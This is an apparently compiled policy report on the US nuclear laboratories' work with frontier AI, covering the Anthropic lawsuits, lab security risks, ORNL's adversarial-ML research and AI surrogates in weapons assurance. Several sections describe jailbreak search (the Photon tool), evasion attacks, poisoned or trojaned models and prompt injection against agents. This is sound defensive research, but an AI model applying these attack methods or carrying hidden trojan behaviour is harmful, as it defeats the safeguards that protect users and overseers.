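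This was a bad way to handle safety testing. The order applied to the government's use of Claude, but the public could still use the model. The Congressional Research Service notes that Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's US chart the day after the order. NNSA was pausing its work with Anthropic just as many more people were trying Claude. A laboratory that loses Claude as a research tool can switch to a model from OpenAI or Google, but an examiner can't find out what information about nuclear weapons Claude can provide by testing Gemini. Any future order of this kind should exempt safety testing, whatever the government thinks of the company.

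### The lawsuits and the position now

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order in the California case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies from carrying out the president's order or keeping in place any instructions to employees or contractors that were based on it. The inclusion of contractors matters for the laboratories they run. Lin delayed the injunction's effect by seven days, so NNSA's instructions could have remained in effect for about a month.

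On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. The Energy Department and other agencies argued that their decisions were "internal IT housekeeping", only a choice among optional AI products. Lin rejected this because agency after agency had cut ties right after the president's post and said it was following his order. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, lists Energy among eight agencies, apart from the Pentagon, whose termination orders she found unlawful.

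The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, was not among the eight. Some of its offices had removed Anthropic's products in early March, but Lin found too little evidence that Commerce had made a final decision.

The Pentagon won the second case, in Washington, which concerned a separate designation it had made under a different law. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it wouldn't perform certain national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on Defense Department work.

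Anthropic petitioned the appeals court again on October 13. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar decisions in three major cases since 2018.

As of early December 2026, Lin's ruling prevents the Energy Department from enforcing the president's order, but the department can still drop Anthropic for lawful reasons. The Washington ruling doesn't directly cover NNSA's own weapons work, because that belongs to the Energy Department, but it probably affects Strategic Partnership Projects that the laboratories do for the Pentagon. A laboratory might therefore have to let a scientist use Claude on one project and forbid it on another.

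Lin wrote in August that the agencies had been complying with her March injunction, so NNSA's orders are presumably no longer in force. But the department has not publicly reported the outcome of its contract review, and there is no public confirmation that NNSA has resumed nuclear-related testing of Claude. Livermore's current access to the model is also unclear.

The two cases also raised the technical question, relevant to every developer, of whether a company can tamper with a model the government uses. The government at first argued that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during a military operation. When the evidence showed that the company had no such access, the government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivering it. Lin noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

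A weapons laboratory should take poisoning seriously, because testers can miss a behavior that appears only under rare conditions. This risk is a reason to test every supplier's models and limit what any of them can do without human approval, rather than to exclude one company, since the same problem would remain with the others.

### Whether the partnerships create too much risk

CSIS warns that close ties between the laboratories and AI companies give attackers more ways to break in. Classified weapons systems run on isolated networks, but scientists do much of the related work, such as preparing data, training models and collaborating, on less restricted systems. If those systems hold both companies' valuable models and nuclear research, a thief looking for commercial secrets might also learn something about weapons.

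The CSIS paper also warns that American officials could mistake such a break-in for spying on the nuclear arsenal and respond too strongly, even if the foreign hacker wanted only the weights of an unreleased model. But CSIS thinks fear of that response might also deter some attackers.

CSIS warns that as the laboratories become harder to break into, attackers will look for copies of their data at less secure partners, such as companies, universities and cloud providers. It cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to take sensitive data.

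The department has strong reasons for working with the companies anyway. The companies have the best general-purpose models, and the laboratories have decades of scientific data and supercomputers that can simulate things that are hard to measure. CSIS describes a possible cycle in which a model proposes an experiment, a supercomputer simulates it, and the results help train a better model. Congress provided $150 million through 2026 for "transformational" models of this kind. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, gives a more immediate reason for the agency's cloud, saying that the weapons sites need shared tools and real-time collaboration to work quickly enough.

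CSIS wants the partnerships to continue. It asks Congress to renew a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and to treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure. It also wants the American Science Cloud, which didn't yet exist when CSIS wrote, to check its members' identities carefully and keep the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

The warning applies much more to some partnerships than to others. When a laboratory runs a company's model weights on an isolated machine such as Venado, the company gets no connection to the laboratory's secrets, and a break-in at the company's offices wouldn't expose what scientists had typed into the model. The remaining dangers are a corrupted model, a careless or disloyal employee, and an attack on the isolated network, which CSIS rightly says is not impossible. The danger is greater when laboratory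 data go out to partners or many institutions log in to the same cloud, because each new account is another that someone could steal.

CSIS gives no example of an attacker reaching nuclear information through one of these partnerships, and it describes a plausible path to escalation without estimating how likely it is. That is still enough to justify its advice about sensitive data. The department can bring a company's model into a secure facility without giving the company the facility's data, and it should insist on this for weapons work.

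## Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research and similar groups

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), in Tennessee, set up the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in September 2023 to build expertise in how attackers could fool or corrupt AI models. A laboratory needs this expertise when it installs a company's model. The center works largely in the open and studies many kinds of AI besides the frontier models that NNSA tests.

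### Leaders and partners

Edmon Begoli, who headed the laboratory's section for advanced intelligent systems, became the founding director and still held the post in March 2026. Amir Sadovnik leads the research. In an interview for R&D World's *AI takes center stage at ORNL, where potential meets risk* (January 2025), Begoli said he wanted to start early because AI systems, unlike ordinary computers, weren't yet being attacked within minutes of going online.

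ORNL announced the center with two federal partners, the Air Force Research Laboratory's information directorate and the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* later also listed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, as a partner. The center began with four subjects: cybersecurity, biometrics (such as face recognition), the analysis of maps and satellite images, and nuclear nonproliferation. It was also meant to test AI products, write reports for the government and educate the public.

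The center's size is unclear. Its page, ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, lists no staff number or budget, and the founding announcement omits what the partners pay.

In May 2024 ORNL and Vanderbilt University agreed to develop ways of showing that military AI is dependable, according to an announcement carried by FORNL (2024), a group of friends of the laboratory. They began with the Air Force's autonomous vehicles, including the X-62A VISTA, a jet that had recently flown the Air Force Secretary through simulated combat under AI control. The partners want to supply the evidence needed for a "Continuous Authorization to Operate", a Pentagon approval that relies on constant monitoring instead of a single inspection and so suits systems that developers keep changing. But proving that an aircraft's autopilot is safe is a different problem from proving that a chatbot won't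 help someone build a bomb, and the methods may have little in common.

### What the center studies

CAISER mainly works on adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. Researchers usually classify the attacks by when they happen and what the attacker knows.

In data poisoning, an attacker adds malicious examples to a model's training data so that the trained model gives wrong answers, perhaps only in situations the attacker chose. CAISER's leaders named the poisoning of large language models as one of the most pressing risks in 2024, according to Inside Defense. Developers train these models on more internet text than anyone can check line by line.

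In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a model that is already in use. ORNL's announcement gives a well-known example in which a few pieces of black tape on a stop sign kept a car's software from recognizing it. Formally, the attacker starts with an input *x* and looks for a change *δ*, smaller than a limit *ε*, that makes the model's answer for *x* + *δ* wrong. A small *ε* makes the change hard for a person to notice.

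In the corresponding attack on a chatbot, called a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. ORNL's *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems* describes a CAISER summit for 40 researchers and guests, where one talk covered ways to influence a language model without access to its inner workings. People who use commercial chatbots over the internet also lack that access.

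CAISER also works on very small models for "edge" devices, such as surveillance drones and sensors that must run for a long time on little power. GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside Oak Ridge National Lab's Pioneer Approach to AI* describes this work and security assessments as the center's two main efforts. To fit a model onto a cheap chip, engineers store its numbers less precisely (quantization), remove connections that matter little (pruning), or make groups of connections share one value (clustering).

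Each step in shrinking a model changes it, so a test of the original doesn't show how well the small version resists attack. Other researchers had studied quantization at length but knew less about the remaining techniques. *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness*, by ORNL researchers, examines the techniques' combined effect, which matters because engineers normally use several together. An enemy can also pick up a fallen drone and study its chip at leisure, which nobody can do with a model on a guarded server.

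Much of the center's work is ordinary cybersecurity. Begoli told ORNL that "we do a lot of AI for cyber operations research", which includes keeping advanced malware from defeating AI-based defenses. In one such project, Koch, Dixon and colleagues, including Sadovnik, studied "polyglot" files in *Where the Polyglots Are* (2024). These files are valid as two file types at once, so they can carry malware past a scanner that checks for only one. The work is useful to any organization with a network, whether or not it uses AI.

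As part of the center's public education, Begoli and a colleague made a fake video that merged their faces into one invented person with Begoli's voice. It took about two hours and $10, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Energy Researchers Aim For Holistic Approach to AI Issues*. Begoli estimated that proving the video fake would take months and more than $100,000. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, since a good detector can be used on many videos.

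### Lantern: attacking one picture at a time

Researchers usually run an evasion attack on thousands of images and measure its success rate, the share that the model gets wrong. Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025), in *Lantern*, point out that a real attacker works differently. Someone who wants to get past a face-recognition system needs to alter only one photograph, and can keep adjusting the attack until it works.

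This is a good objection to the usual measure. Suppose an attack succeeds on only 5 percent of images at any given setting. An attacker who tries 60 settings on one image would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. In practice they aren't fully independent, because an image that resists one setting will often resist the next. Even so, a low average can make a system's owner overconfident.

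CAISER's Lantern program lets users build such attacks by hand. The user uploads a picture, chooses a model and an attack, and marks the part of the picture that may change. Lantern then shows the original, the altered version and the difference between them. Its attacks come from a public library that includes more than 30 evasion attacks. Lantern reads each attack's code to create the right sliders and menus automatically, so a researcher can add a new attack in a few lines of code.

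The paper has two demonstrations. In one, the user tries to make a classifier mistake a minivan for a sports car by changing only the area around the bumper. Young and colleagues call this attack successful, but their text says, probably by mistake, that the model labeled the altered picture a minivan. In the other, they attack a face-recognition model with a standard method at several values of *ε*. Above 0.1, the picture looks noisy and suspicious. They then change other settings, including how the method measures the size of a change, and get a much subtler result.

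Two demonstrations can show that Lantern works, but not how well. Young and colleagues report no success rates, and they didn't test their claim that the tool is useful to non-experts. Both demonstrations use digital pictures, whereas a security camera records real faces in changing light. Young and colleagues suggest connecting Lantern to a testing program that would add quantitative results. ORNL paid for the research from its internal research fund.

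### SelfGrader: reading a model's doubts

ORNL is also researching defenses, including models with guardrails built in. One of its scientists, Olivera Kotevska, helped three researchers at the University of Nevada, Reno, design an external guardrail. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade each question before it reaches a chatbot. If the grade is too high, the chatbot never receives the question and the user gets a standard refusal.

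Many guardrails ask a model whether a question is safe and then look for a word such as "unsafe" in the reply. But a model's wording is partly random, and no list of warning words is complete. SelfGrader instead asks for a digit from 0 (harmless) to 9 (malicious). It then averages the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gives it, rather than using the one digit the model would print.

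Suppose the model gives a 50 percent probability to 8, 30 percent to 6 and 20 percent to 1. The average is 4 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 6. The printed answer would probably have been 8, which hides the model's doubt. SelfGrader then asks the opposite question, how *benign* the request is, and combines the two averages:

score = ½ × malice + ½ × (9 − benignness)

If the benignness average is 2, the score is ½ × 6 + ½ × 7 = 6.5. Asking both ways reduces the effect of a model's bias toward high or low numbers. The operator decides which score is high enough to block a question.

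The digits mean nothing by themselves, so the operator includes graded examples in the instructions. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough good examples, the score will very probably fall within a fixed distance of the correct one. That distance is the sum of the errors in the examples' grades, the mismatch between the digits and real differences in severity, and nine times the model's learning and approximation errors. The factor of nine makes the guarantee rather loose. If the learning and approximation errors add up to 0.1, they alone allow the score to be off by 0.9 on a nine-point scale. The proof also covers only questions within a defined range, and jailbreaks are meant to fall outside the range the defender thought of.

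In tests that included attacks that adapted to earlier replies, Zhang and colleagues found that SelfGrader resisted strongly, raised few false alarms and added little delay. These results are encouraging, but researchers have often broken defenses that did well in their designers' own tests, usually by designing a stronger attack for that defense. SelfGrader also grades only the question, not the answer, so someone could get a dangerous request past it by splitting the request into several innocent ones.

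A method like this could help on classified machines, where a developer's own safeguards may be missing. The operator can change the grading examples to fit new rules, as Zhang and colleagues tried with a stricter set, so a weapons laboratory could write examples for its own setting. It couldn't use the score to enforce the need-to-know rule, though, because the same question may be proper from one scientist and improper from another.

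### Photon and the Frontier supercomputer

Lantern has to be operated by a person, while Photon, the other tool CAISER promotes, automates the search for attacks. Begoli told GovCIO that a security assessment takes people "months and months", while an agency may want to start using a model within a month.

By late March 2026 the laboratory had described how it works in ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*. The researchers adapted DeepHyper, software that looks for the best settings for training a neural network. Photon uses the same kind of search to find the settings that make an attack work best. It proceeds in a loop:

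1. Photon takes known attacks from a catalog of published research and tries them on the target model.
2. It refines the attacks that worked.
3. Meanwhile, it keeps trying different approaches, in case there is a weakness that the successful attacks don't touch.
4. It repeats this until the model's performance stops getting worse.

The search needs to balance the second and third steps, because refining only the best attack would reveal a lot about one weakness but miss the others, and trying only new attacks would never show how bad any weakness is.

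Photon runs many attack programs at once, and they share results directly. If one finds an approach that works, the rest can adopt it right away. Usually, a central program hands out the work and collects the results, but with thousands of processors, the other programs end up waiting for it.

Photon runs on Frontier, ORNL's largest supercomputer. ORNL reports that Photon can run 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour and that it kept 1,920 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) busy more than 95 percent of the time. If both figures come from the same run, each GPU handled about 31 prompts an hour, or about one every two minutes. That is slow for a chatbot, probably because a large model occupies several GPUs and Photon must also compose each attack and evaluate the reply.

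ORNL says human red teams could need years to do as much. That is about right for one person, who would need 600 working days to get through 60,000 prompts at 100 a day. A team of 20 would finish in six weeks and might think of approaches that aren't in any catalog. Photon is clearly better at finding rare failures. If a certain kind of prompt gets through once in 10,000 attempts, someone who tries it 300 times has a 3 percent chance of seeing it succeed, while 60,000 attempts would reveal it more than 99 percent of the time. A public chatbot with millions of users will have failures that rare every day.

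These figures describe how fast Photon works, but ORNL gives none for how much it finds. ORNL doesn't name the models Photon attacked, report the share of attacks that succeeded, or identify any weakness that Photon found and people had missed. ORNL says the search covers the whole range of settings, but that range comes from published attacks. The loop stops when Photon finds no further improvements, though a more skilled attacker might still find some.

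Deciding what counts as a success is also difficult. With an image classifier, a program can check whether the label is wrong. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) explains that determining whether a chatbot's answer could do harm takes careful evaluation, often by people. Nobody can read 60,000 answers an hour, so Photon must leave most of the judging to software. If that software misclassified 1 percent of harmless answers as harmful, it could report up to 600 false successes an hour, and the search would waste time refining attacks that don't work.

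For nuclear questions, the software would need access to classified answers. Frontier is part of an Office of Science user facility where outside researchers do open work, so it isn't a natural place to use them. Photon could still help NNSA indirectly by finding wordings that get past a model's refusals on harmless stand-in questions. Cleared staff could then try the same wordings in a classified setting.

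Frontier helps most when the target model also runs on Frontier, which requires access to the model's weights. ORNL can easily get the weights of a downloadable model, but a company with a private model would have to share the weights or let ORNL send huge numbers of hostile prompts to its servers. Results for downloadable models would also be the best ones to publish, because other researchers could check them on the same weights. ORNL could report how often Photon's attacks succeeded against each model without printing the prompts.

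### Work at other laboratories

Argonne National Laboratory studies what can go wrong when scientists rely on a language model. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026) divides trustworthiness into reliability (accurate and reproducible answers), safety (the prevention of unintended physical harm) and security. Chaturvedi and colleagues worry about biological accidents and explosions as models become autonomous "AI scientists". Their concrete result is the multi-agent system for writing test prompts described earlier. Argonne says the system was needed because most existing tests of resistance to attack are for general-purpose AI and overlook the problems of research. The paper was released under a license that lets anyone reuse it.

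ORNL has a similar scheme in *Reliability, Resiliency, and Responsibility* (2025), which covers whether a language model works in real applications, withstands threats, and meets ethical and social standards. Argonne's scheme is better for a laboratory because it has a separate category for accidents. For example, a model that confidently recommends the wrong solvent can cause an injury even if no one has attacked it and it has broken no ethical rule.

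Sandia has worked on trojans, which are hidden behaviors that someone plants in a model. A trojan appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal it. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran a program on the problem and published its final report in January 2026. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) lists a Sandia team among the groups that did the testing and evaluation, with others from NIST, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

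This research is directly relevant to the dispute over Claude, because poisoning a model before delivery amounts to planting a trojan. With a reliable detector, a weapons laboratory could check each new model for trojans, whoever made it, and the government would have less need to argue about a supplier's motives.

Other laboratories have focused on joint projects. Los Alamos planned its biology study with OpenAI, and Pacific Northwest supplies most of the Genesis safety team. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) proposes a larger project for the NNSA laboratories, an "AI Factory for Defense Science" that would speed up research and support evaluations of how adversaries could use AI to create new threats and weaken American defenses. Such evaluations would cover more than whether a chatbot can reveal secret information. They would also be hard to publish, since a convincing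 account of how AI could defeat a defense would help adversaries.

### What a laboratory can add

The national laboratories' most obvious advantage over universities is computing power. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, lends computers to safety researchers outside industry, and its *Compute Cluster* page lists 80 GPUs. Photon used 24 times as many, though of a different make. The laboratories don't have this advantage over the leading AI companies, which have plenty of GPUs and can also see their models' weights, their training data and the attacks that real users attempt.

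A laboratory has more to offer where AI meets physical equipment and government systems. CAISER can test AI-based network defenses on a cyber range, a closed network where researchers release malware and watch what happens, and it works with a laboratory for drones, vehicles and robots. It also sees the problems of many agencies, and Sadovnik said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Energy Lab Officials Highlight Importance of AI Security* that one of the center's goals is to take lessons from one agency to another. If Homeland Security's face-recognition software has a flaw, a company has little reason to tell the Air Force, but a laboratory that works for both can, with its sponsors' permission, check the Air Force's software for the same flaw.

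A university group with a few GPUs could have produced either Lantern or SelfGrader without the laboratory's resources, and three of SelfGrader's four creators work at a university. Photon and the research on drones and cyber defense make better use of the laboratory.

Only some of the center's work is relevant to frontier models. Research on poisoned language models is, and so are Photon's jailbreaks, because someone could misuse a commercial chatbot by getting around its refusals. The work on altered photographs, face recognition, tiny models and malware is mostly conventional adversarial machine learning or cybersecurity. That work is still useful, because the agencies that support the center use cameras, drones and networks, whose failures can kill people. But readers who take "AI security research" to mean research on the most capable models will overestimate how much of it ORNL does.

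The center's list of research pillars also omits models that deceive their operators or evade their control. The center mainly studies attacks by outsiders, as do most of the Genesis safety projects. The two problems overlap more as AI systems become agents, because an attacker who hides instructions in a web page or a document can turn someone else's agent against its owner. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, examined agents as weapons and defenses in cyber conflict. NIST (2026) has since made attacks on agents the focus of its draft guide to adversarial machine learning, released on November 9 and open for comment until December 18. A tool like Photon, which tries one prompt after another, would need considerable changes to test an agent that works for hours, reads thousands of documents and can act on any of them.

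## Assuring AI used in nuclear weapons work

An AI tool that resists every attack can still give a wrong answer. Engineers usually discover such mistakes by building and testing what they designed. The United States stopped full nuclear tests in 1992, so its weapons scientists must decide whether to trust a computation without exploding the weapon. They developed methods for this long before they used AI, and are now trying to extend them to trained models.

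### Trusting a computation without a nuclear test

NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program (ASC) builds the codes that simulate nuclear weapons. Scientists check the codes against records of old underground tests and against new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing FY25 Implementation Plan* (2024) assigns this checking to a separate subprogram, called verification and validation.

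Verification means checking that a code solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that its answers match the real world. Suppose a code calculates the temperature of a liter of water on a stove. To verify it, programmers can compare its answer with a case they can solve by hand, or divide the water into smaller and smaller cells and check whether the answer approaches a fixed value. To validate it, they can compare its answer with a thermometer reading from the pot. A code that assumes water always boils at 100°C could pass verification but fail validation at Los Alamos, where the altitude lowers the boiling point to about 93°C.

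Uncertainty quantification estimates how wrong an answer might be. If a stove delivers between 95 and 105 percent of its rated heat, a calculated temperature rise of 60 degrees could be anywhere from 57 to 63. Weapons scientists compare this uncertainty with the margin, the gap between a part's predicted performance and the minimum it needs. If a part must score at least 100 and the code predicts 120, the margin is 20. The part should pass if the uncertainty is 8, but it might fail if the uncertainty is 25. Schroeder noted in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* that there were still no formal processes for judging how credible such an analysis is.

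Some of the conditions a weapon goes through are fairly easy to measure. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes a rocket flight called Atrax that recorded the vibration a vehicle undergoes as it re-enters the atmosphere. Engineers are using the data to check their models for the W93, a new submarine-launched warhead. Nobody can take a comparable measurement of the nuclear explosion. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory acknowledges that aging has moved the stockpile further from the weapons that were tested, so the old test records become weaker evidence with time.

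### What changes when a model learns the physics

A physics code solves equations step by step. A surrogate model instead learns from many runs of that code to predict the output for a given input. It can replace the whole code or only a slow part, such as the calculation of how a material responds to pressure.

Verification is the hardest of the three checks to carry over to machine learning. In the Sandia slides *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, Acquesta (2024) points out that machine learning models "do not start with equations", so the usual check, whether the equations were solved correctly, does not apply. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any continuous function, but training may get stuck on a mediocre network and never find the right one.

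Validation carries over better, as long as scientists keep the data they check with separate from the data they train on. ASC aims to have shared tools that maintain this separation by fiscal year 2027. However, real data is scarce. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) wants to use its "unique weapons testing data" to build frontier-class models, which would probably improve them. But the country isn't conducting new underground tests, and scientists can't use an old test as an independent check once its data has gone into training.

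A surrogate also adds its own uncertainties, which come from the network's design and how well it trained. When it is part of a larger code, its errors can build up. If each step made the answer 0.1 percent too large, after 1,000 steps it would be about 2.7 times the correct value. Errors often partly cancel, so the total error is usually smaller, but scientists need to test the complete code with the surrogate in place, not only the surrogate by itself. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, warn that good practice in this field has lagged behind.

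### A surrogate that fails outside its range

The pot of water is enough to show the main danger. In this example, an open pot at sea level holds one liter of water at 20°C, and no heat escapes. Each 4.2 kilojoules (kJ) of heat warms the water by one degree until it boils. After that, the temperature stays at 100°C while the water turns to steam.

Suppose the full code includes boiling but is slow, so a laboratory trains a surrogate on four of its runs, at 42, 126, 210 and 294 kJ. The water reaches 30, 50, 70 and 90°C in these runs, and the surrogate learns a straight line:

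temperature = 20 + heat ÷ 4.2

The laboratory then compares the surrogate with runs it didn't train on:

| Heat added | Inside the training range? | Full code | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 kJ | Yes | 40°C | 40°C | 0 |
| 252 kJ | Yes | 80°C | 80°C | 0 |
| 336 kJ | No | 100°C | 100°C | 0 |
| 424 kJ | No | 100°C | 121°C | 21°C |
| 504 kJ | No | 100°C | 140°C | 40°C |

The surrogate is perfect inside its range and slightly beyond it, but then goes badly wrong because none of its training runs included boiling. *Roadmap for warm dense matter physics* (2025) notes that surrogates in general tend to do well as "interpolators of the physics on which they were trained".

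A common check is to hold some runs out of training and see how well the surrogate predicts them. Kirsch, a doctoral student and Sandia intern, used this method to estimate a surrogate's error. Here, if all the held-out runs lay between 42 and 294 kJ, the check would miss any error at 504 kJ and could misleadingly estimate the surrogate's error as zero.

The laboratory has several better ways to catch the problem. The software can record the training range and warn anyone who asks about 424 kJ. It can also enforce a known physical limit, in this case that water in an open pot doesn't get hotter than its boiling point. Most directly, someone can run the full code at the point that matters, which would reveal the 21-degree error at once. Such runs are getting easier because Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer is about 20 times as fast as its predecessor, according to AFCEA, a defense technology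 association.

A range check is much harder with many inputs. Each of 20 measurements of a design might fall within its own range while the combination resembles nothing in the training data. Trying every combination of just one high and one low value for each measurement would take 2²⁰ runs, or about a million.

Searching for the best design makes the problem worse. An engineer who wants to sterilize instruments at 121°C could use the surrogate to calculate how much heat to add, and it would give 424 kJ, though water in an open pot never gets that hot. A program that searches thousands of designs tends to pick out errors like this one, since an error in the surrogate's prediction can make a design look excellent. The laboratories are automating such searches. R&D World describes MADA, a Livermore-led system of AI agents that runs simulations, and quotes Livermore's Jon Belof as saying it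 puts AI "in the driver's seat of a supercomputer".

All the comparisons in the table test the surrogate only against the code, so they also can't detect errors in the code. If the code left out boiling, the two would agree at 504 kJ and both be wrong, and only a temperature measurement would reveal the error.

### What the laboratories use AI for

The three weapons laboratories and NNSA set out their plans in a joint strategy, written in 2023 and released the following March. Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy 2023*, describe uses at every stage of a warhead's life:

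- **Discovery:** finding new materials, such as safer high explosives.
- **Design:** exploring more options with surrogates, some of them up to 1,000 times faster than direct simulation with "only limited degradation in accuracy". A ten-hour calculation would take 36 seconds.
- **Manufacturing and certification:** looking for defects in parts, much as software helps doctors read medical scans.
- **Maintenance:** comparing measurements of a weapon with its digital copy, and helping to find the cause of a defect.

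They also planned to tune language models on classified data in fiscal year 2024 to make an assistant that could help new weapons designers learn from earlier work. By October 2025 NNSA was using AI to maintain and modernize every current warhead, according to written answers to the Senate from David Beck, the nominee to run its defense programs. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he expected AI to become "an indispensable tool". The public statements don't show how much any particular warhead depends on AI.

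Ahrens and colleagues concede that the laboratories don't yet know how to establish trust in AI to the standard they apply to other simulations. Until they do, the strategy restricts AI in high-consequence decisions to "validated solutions" or to work with a human in the loop. This rule is sensible but loose, because it doesn't define how much validation is enough, and a human helps only if they can notice a mistake, such as an answer of 121°C for the boiling point of water.

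Sandia has a more exact scale, which it developed for ordinary simulations and is adapting to AI. The evidence it requires depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do and how heavily the decision relies on the model. Acquesta gives the levels for uncertainty quantification:

| Level | Typical use | Evidence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Early scoping studies | Expert judgment only |
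| 1 | Support for design | Informal studies of which inputs matter; many strong assumptions |
| 2 | Support for qualifying a part | Measured effects for most inputs; some peer review |
| 3 | Certification based on the model | Comprehensive analysis; no significant assumptions; independent peer review |

This scale makes it reasonable to use a surrogate for early design work long before anyone would certify a warhead with it. A designer can screen 10,000 ideas with the rough surrogate, then run the full code on the best ten. The remaining risk is that the surrogate rejects a good design, which would miss an opportunity but wouldn't put a bad part into a weapon.

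Sandia News lists further questions for AI models, including whether the training data are representative and which physical phenomena the model has to preserve. A full answer is some way off, since ASC's target for AI methods and validation techniques "suitable for stockpile applications" is fiscal year 2029. Acquesta had expected the FASST program to continue the work on credibility, but the program is unfunded. There is also pressure to move quickly. "Not taking a risk is a risk" was one message of a two-day summit, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia accelerates AI innovation for nuclear deterrence*.

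### Aires Tide

On June 24, 2026, NNSA announced Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle with no warhead for measuring the heat and vibration a weapon would undergo on the way to its target. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* explains that AI tools helped design the vehicle's internal shape, place its sensors and power equipment, and improve how it handles heat and stress. A 3D printer then made the 11-foot metal body in less than six days. Williams (2026) writes in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the design program was a commercial frontier model, which he doesn't name, running on the laboratories' isolated classified computers.

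NNSA (2026) says the result was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". By Sandia's dates, designing, building and testing several vehicles took five months, compared with about two years normally, which is a little under five times faster. The two figures may measure different things, since NNSA's refers to manufacturing. Neither account gives a dollar cost, identifies the older vehicle used for comparison, or separates the contribution of AI from that of 3D printing, which may account for much of the saving. Sandia built Aires Tide as a demonstrator, "not for production", so Sandia may have skipped checks that a production vehicle would need.

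In May the laboratories dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over Utah. Sandia describes a May 19 drop that used a half-scale version and a balloon. NNSA calls both tests successful, but they provide very little evidence about whether the design would survive the heat of re-entry. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height would reach only about 440 meters per second, while a warhead from a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at around 7,000.

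The public accounts also omit how closely the measurements matched the predictions, which is the most useful result for assurance. NNSA could probably publish a rough comparison for the half-scale vehicle without revealing anything about a warhead. Still, Aires Tide was a good choice for a first project. If the AI makes a mistake, the laboratories lose a prototype and learn something, although they can't test the nuclear part of a weapon this way.

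### Who checks the work

Most information about warhead designs, underground tests and the behavior of plutonium in an explosion is Restricted Data, so outsiders can't check a surrogate trained on it. The public versions of the unclassified plans are also incomplete. The ASC plan omits its appendix on verification and validation, which it lists as "available upon request" from the program office.

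Inside the program, a committee usually reviews each major milestone. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says the committee must include at least one person from a different NNSA simulation program, unless the responsible federal manager agrees otherwise. The chair or another "credible" source signs a memorandum stating whether the work met its criteria, and NNSA archives the memorandum with the technical report. Members of a 2023 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, also reviewed the AI strategy. The strategy acknowledges their comments but doesn't reproduce them.

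These reviewers understand the physics and have the clearances, but most of them belong to the small community whose work they are judging. Los Alamos and Livermore both design nuclear explosives, so they can provide some independence by checking each other's work. They would lose part of that benefit if they relied on the same commercial model or the same training data, because a shared mistake could pass both reviews. Each should keep some checks that don't use the other's AI tools.

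### A proposal for common rules

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, which proposes a single framework for assessing AI risks in both warhead work and nuclear command and control, the systems that warn of attacks and carry the president's orders. Under the proposal, NNSA would write the framework with DARPA, US Strategic Command and two Pentagon policy offices. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would put it into practice. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the Energy and Defense departments settle plans for the arsenal.

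The framework would test how often a model makes things up, using data close to its real task. It would also test whether operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure trust the model too much. Red teams would attack the model and its operators together. The proposal calls for stricter oversight where a failure could lead to escalation. It rates the modeling of aging warheads as less risky because that work is largely internal to the Energy Department, but notes that a poorly secured model could still leak weapons data.

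That ranking is right about urgency, since a false warning of attack could leave a president only minutes to respond. But an error in assessing an aging warhead could go unnoticed for years, because nobody will detonate the warhead to check. The proposed tests would also fill a gap in the laboratories' verification and validation methods, which were developed for physics codes and provide little help in judging whether a tired designer will believe a fluent but false answer from a language model.

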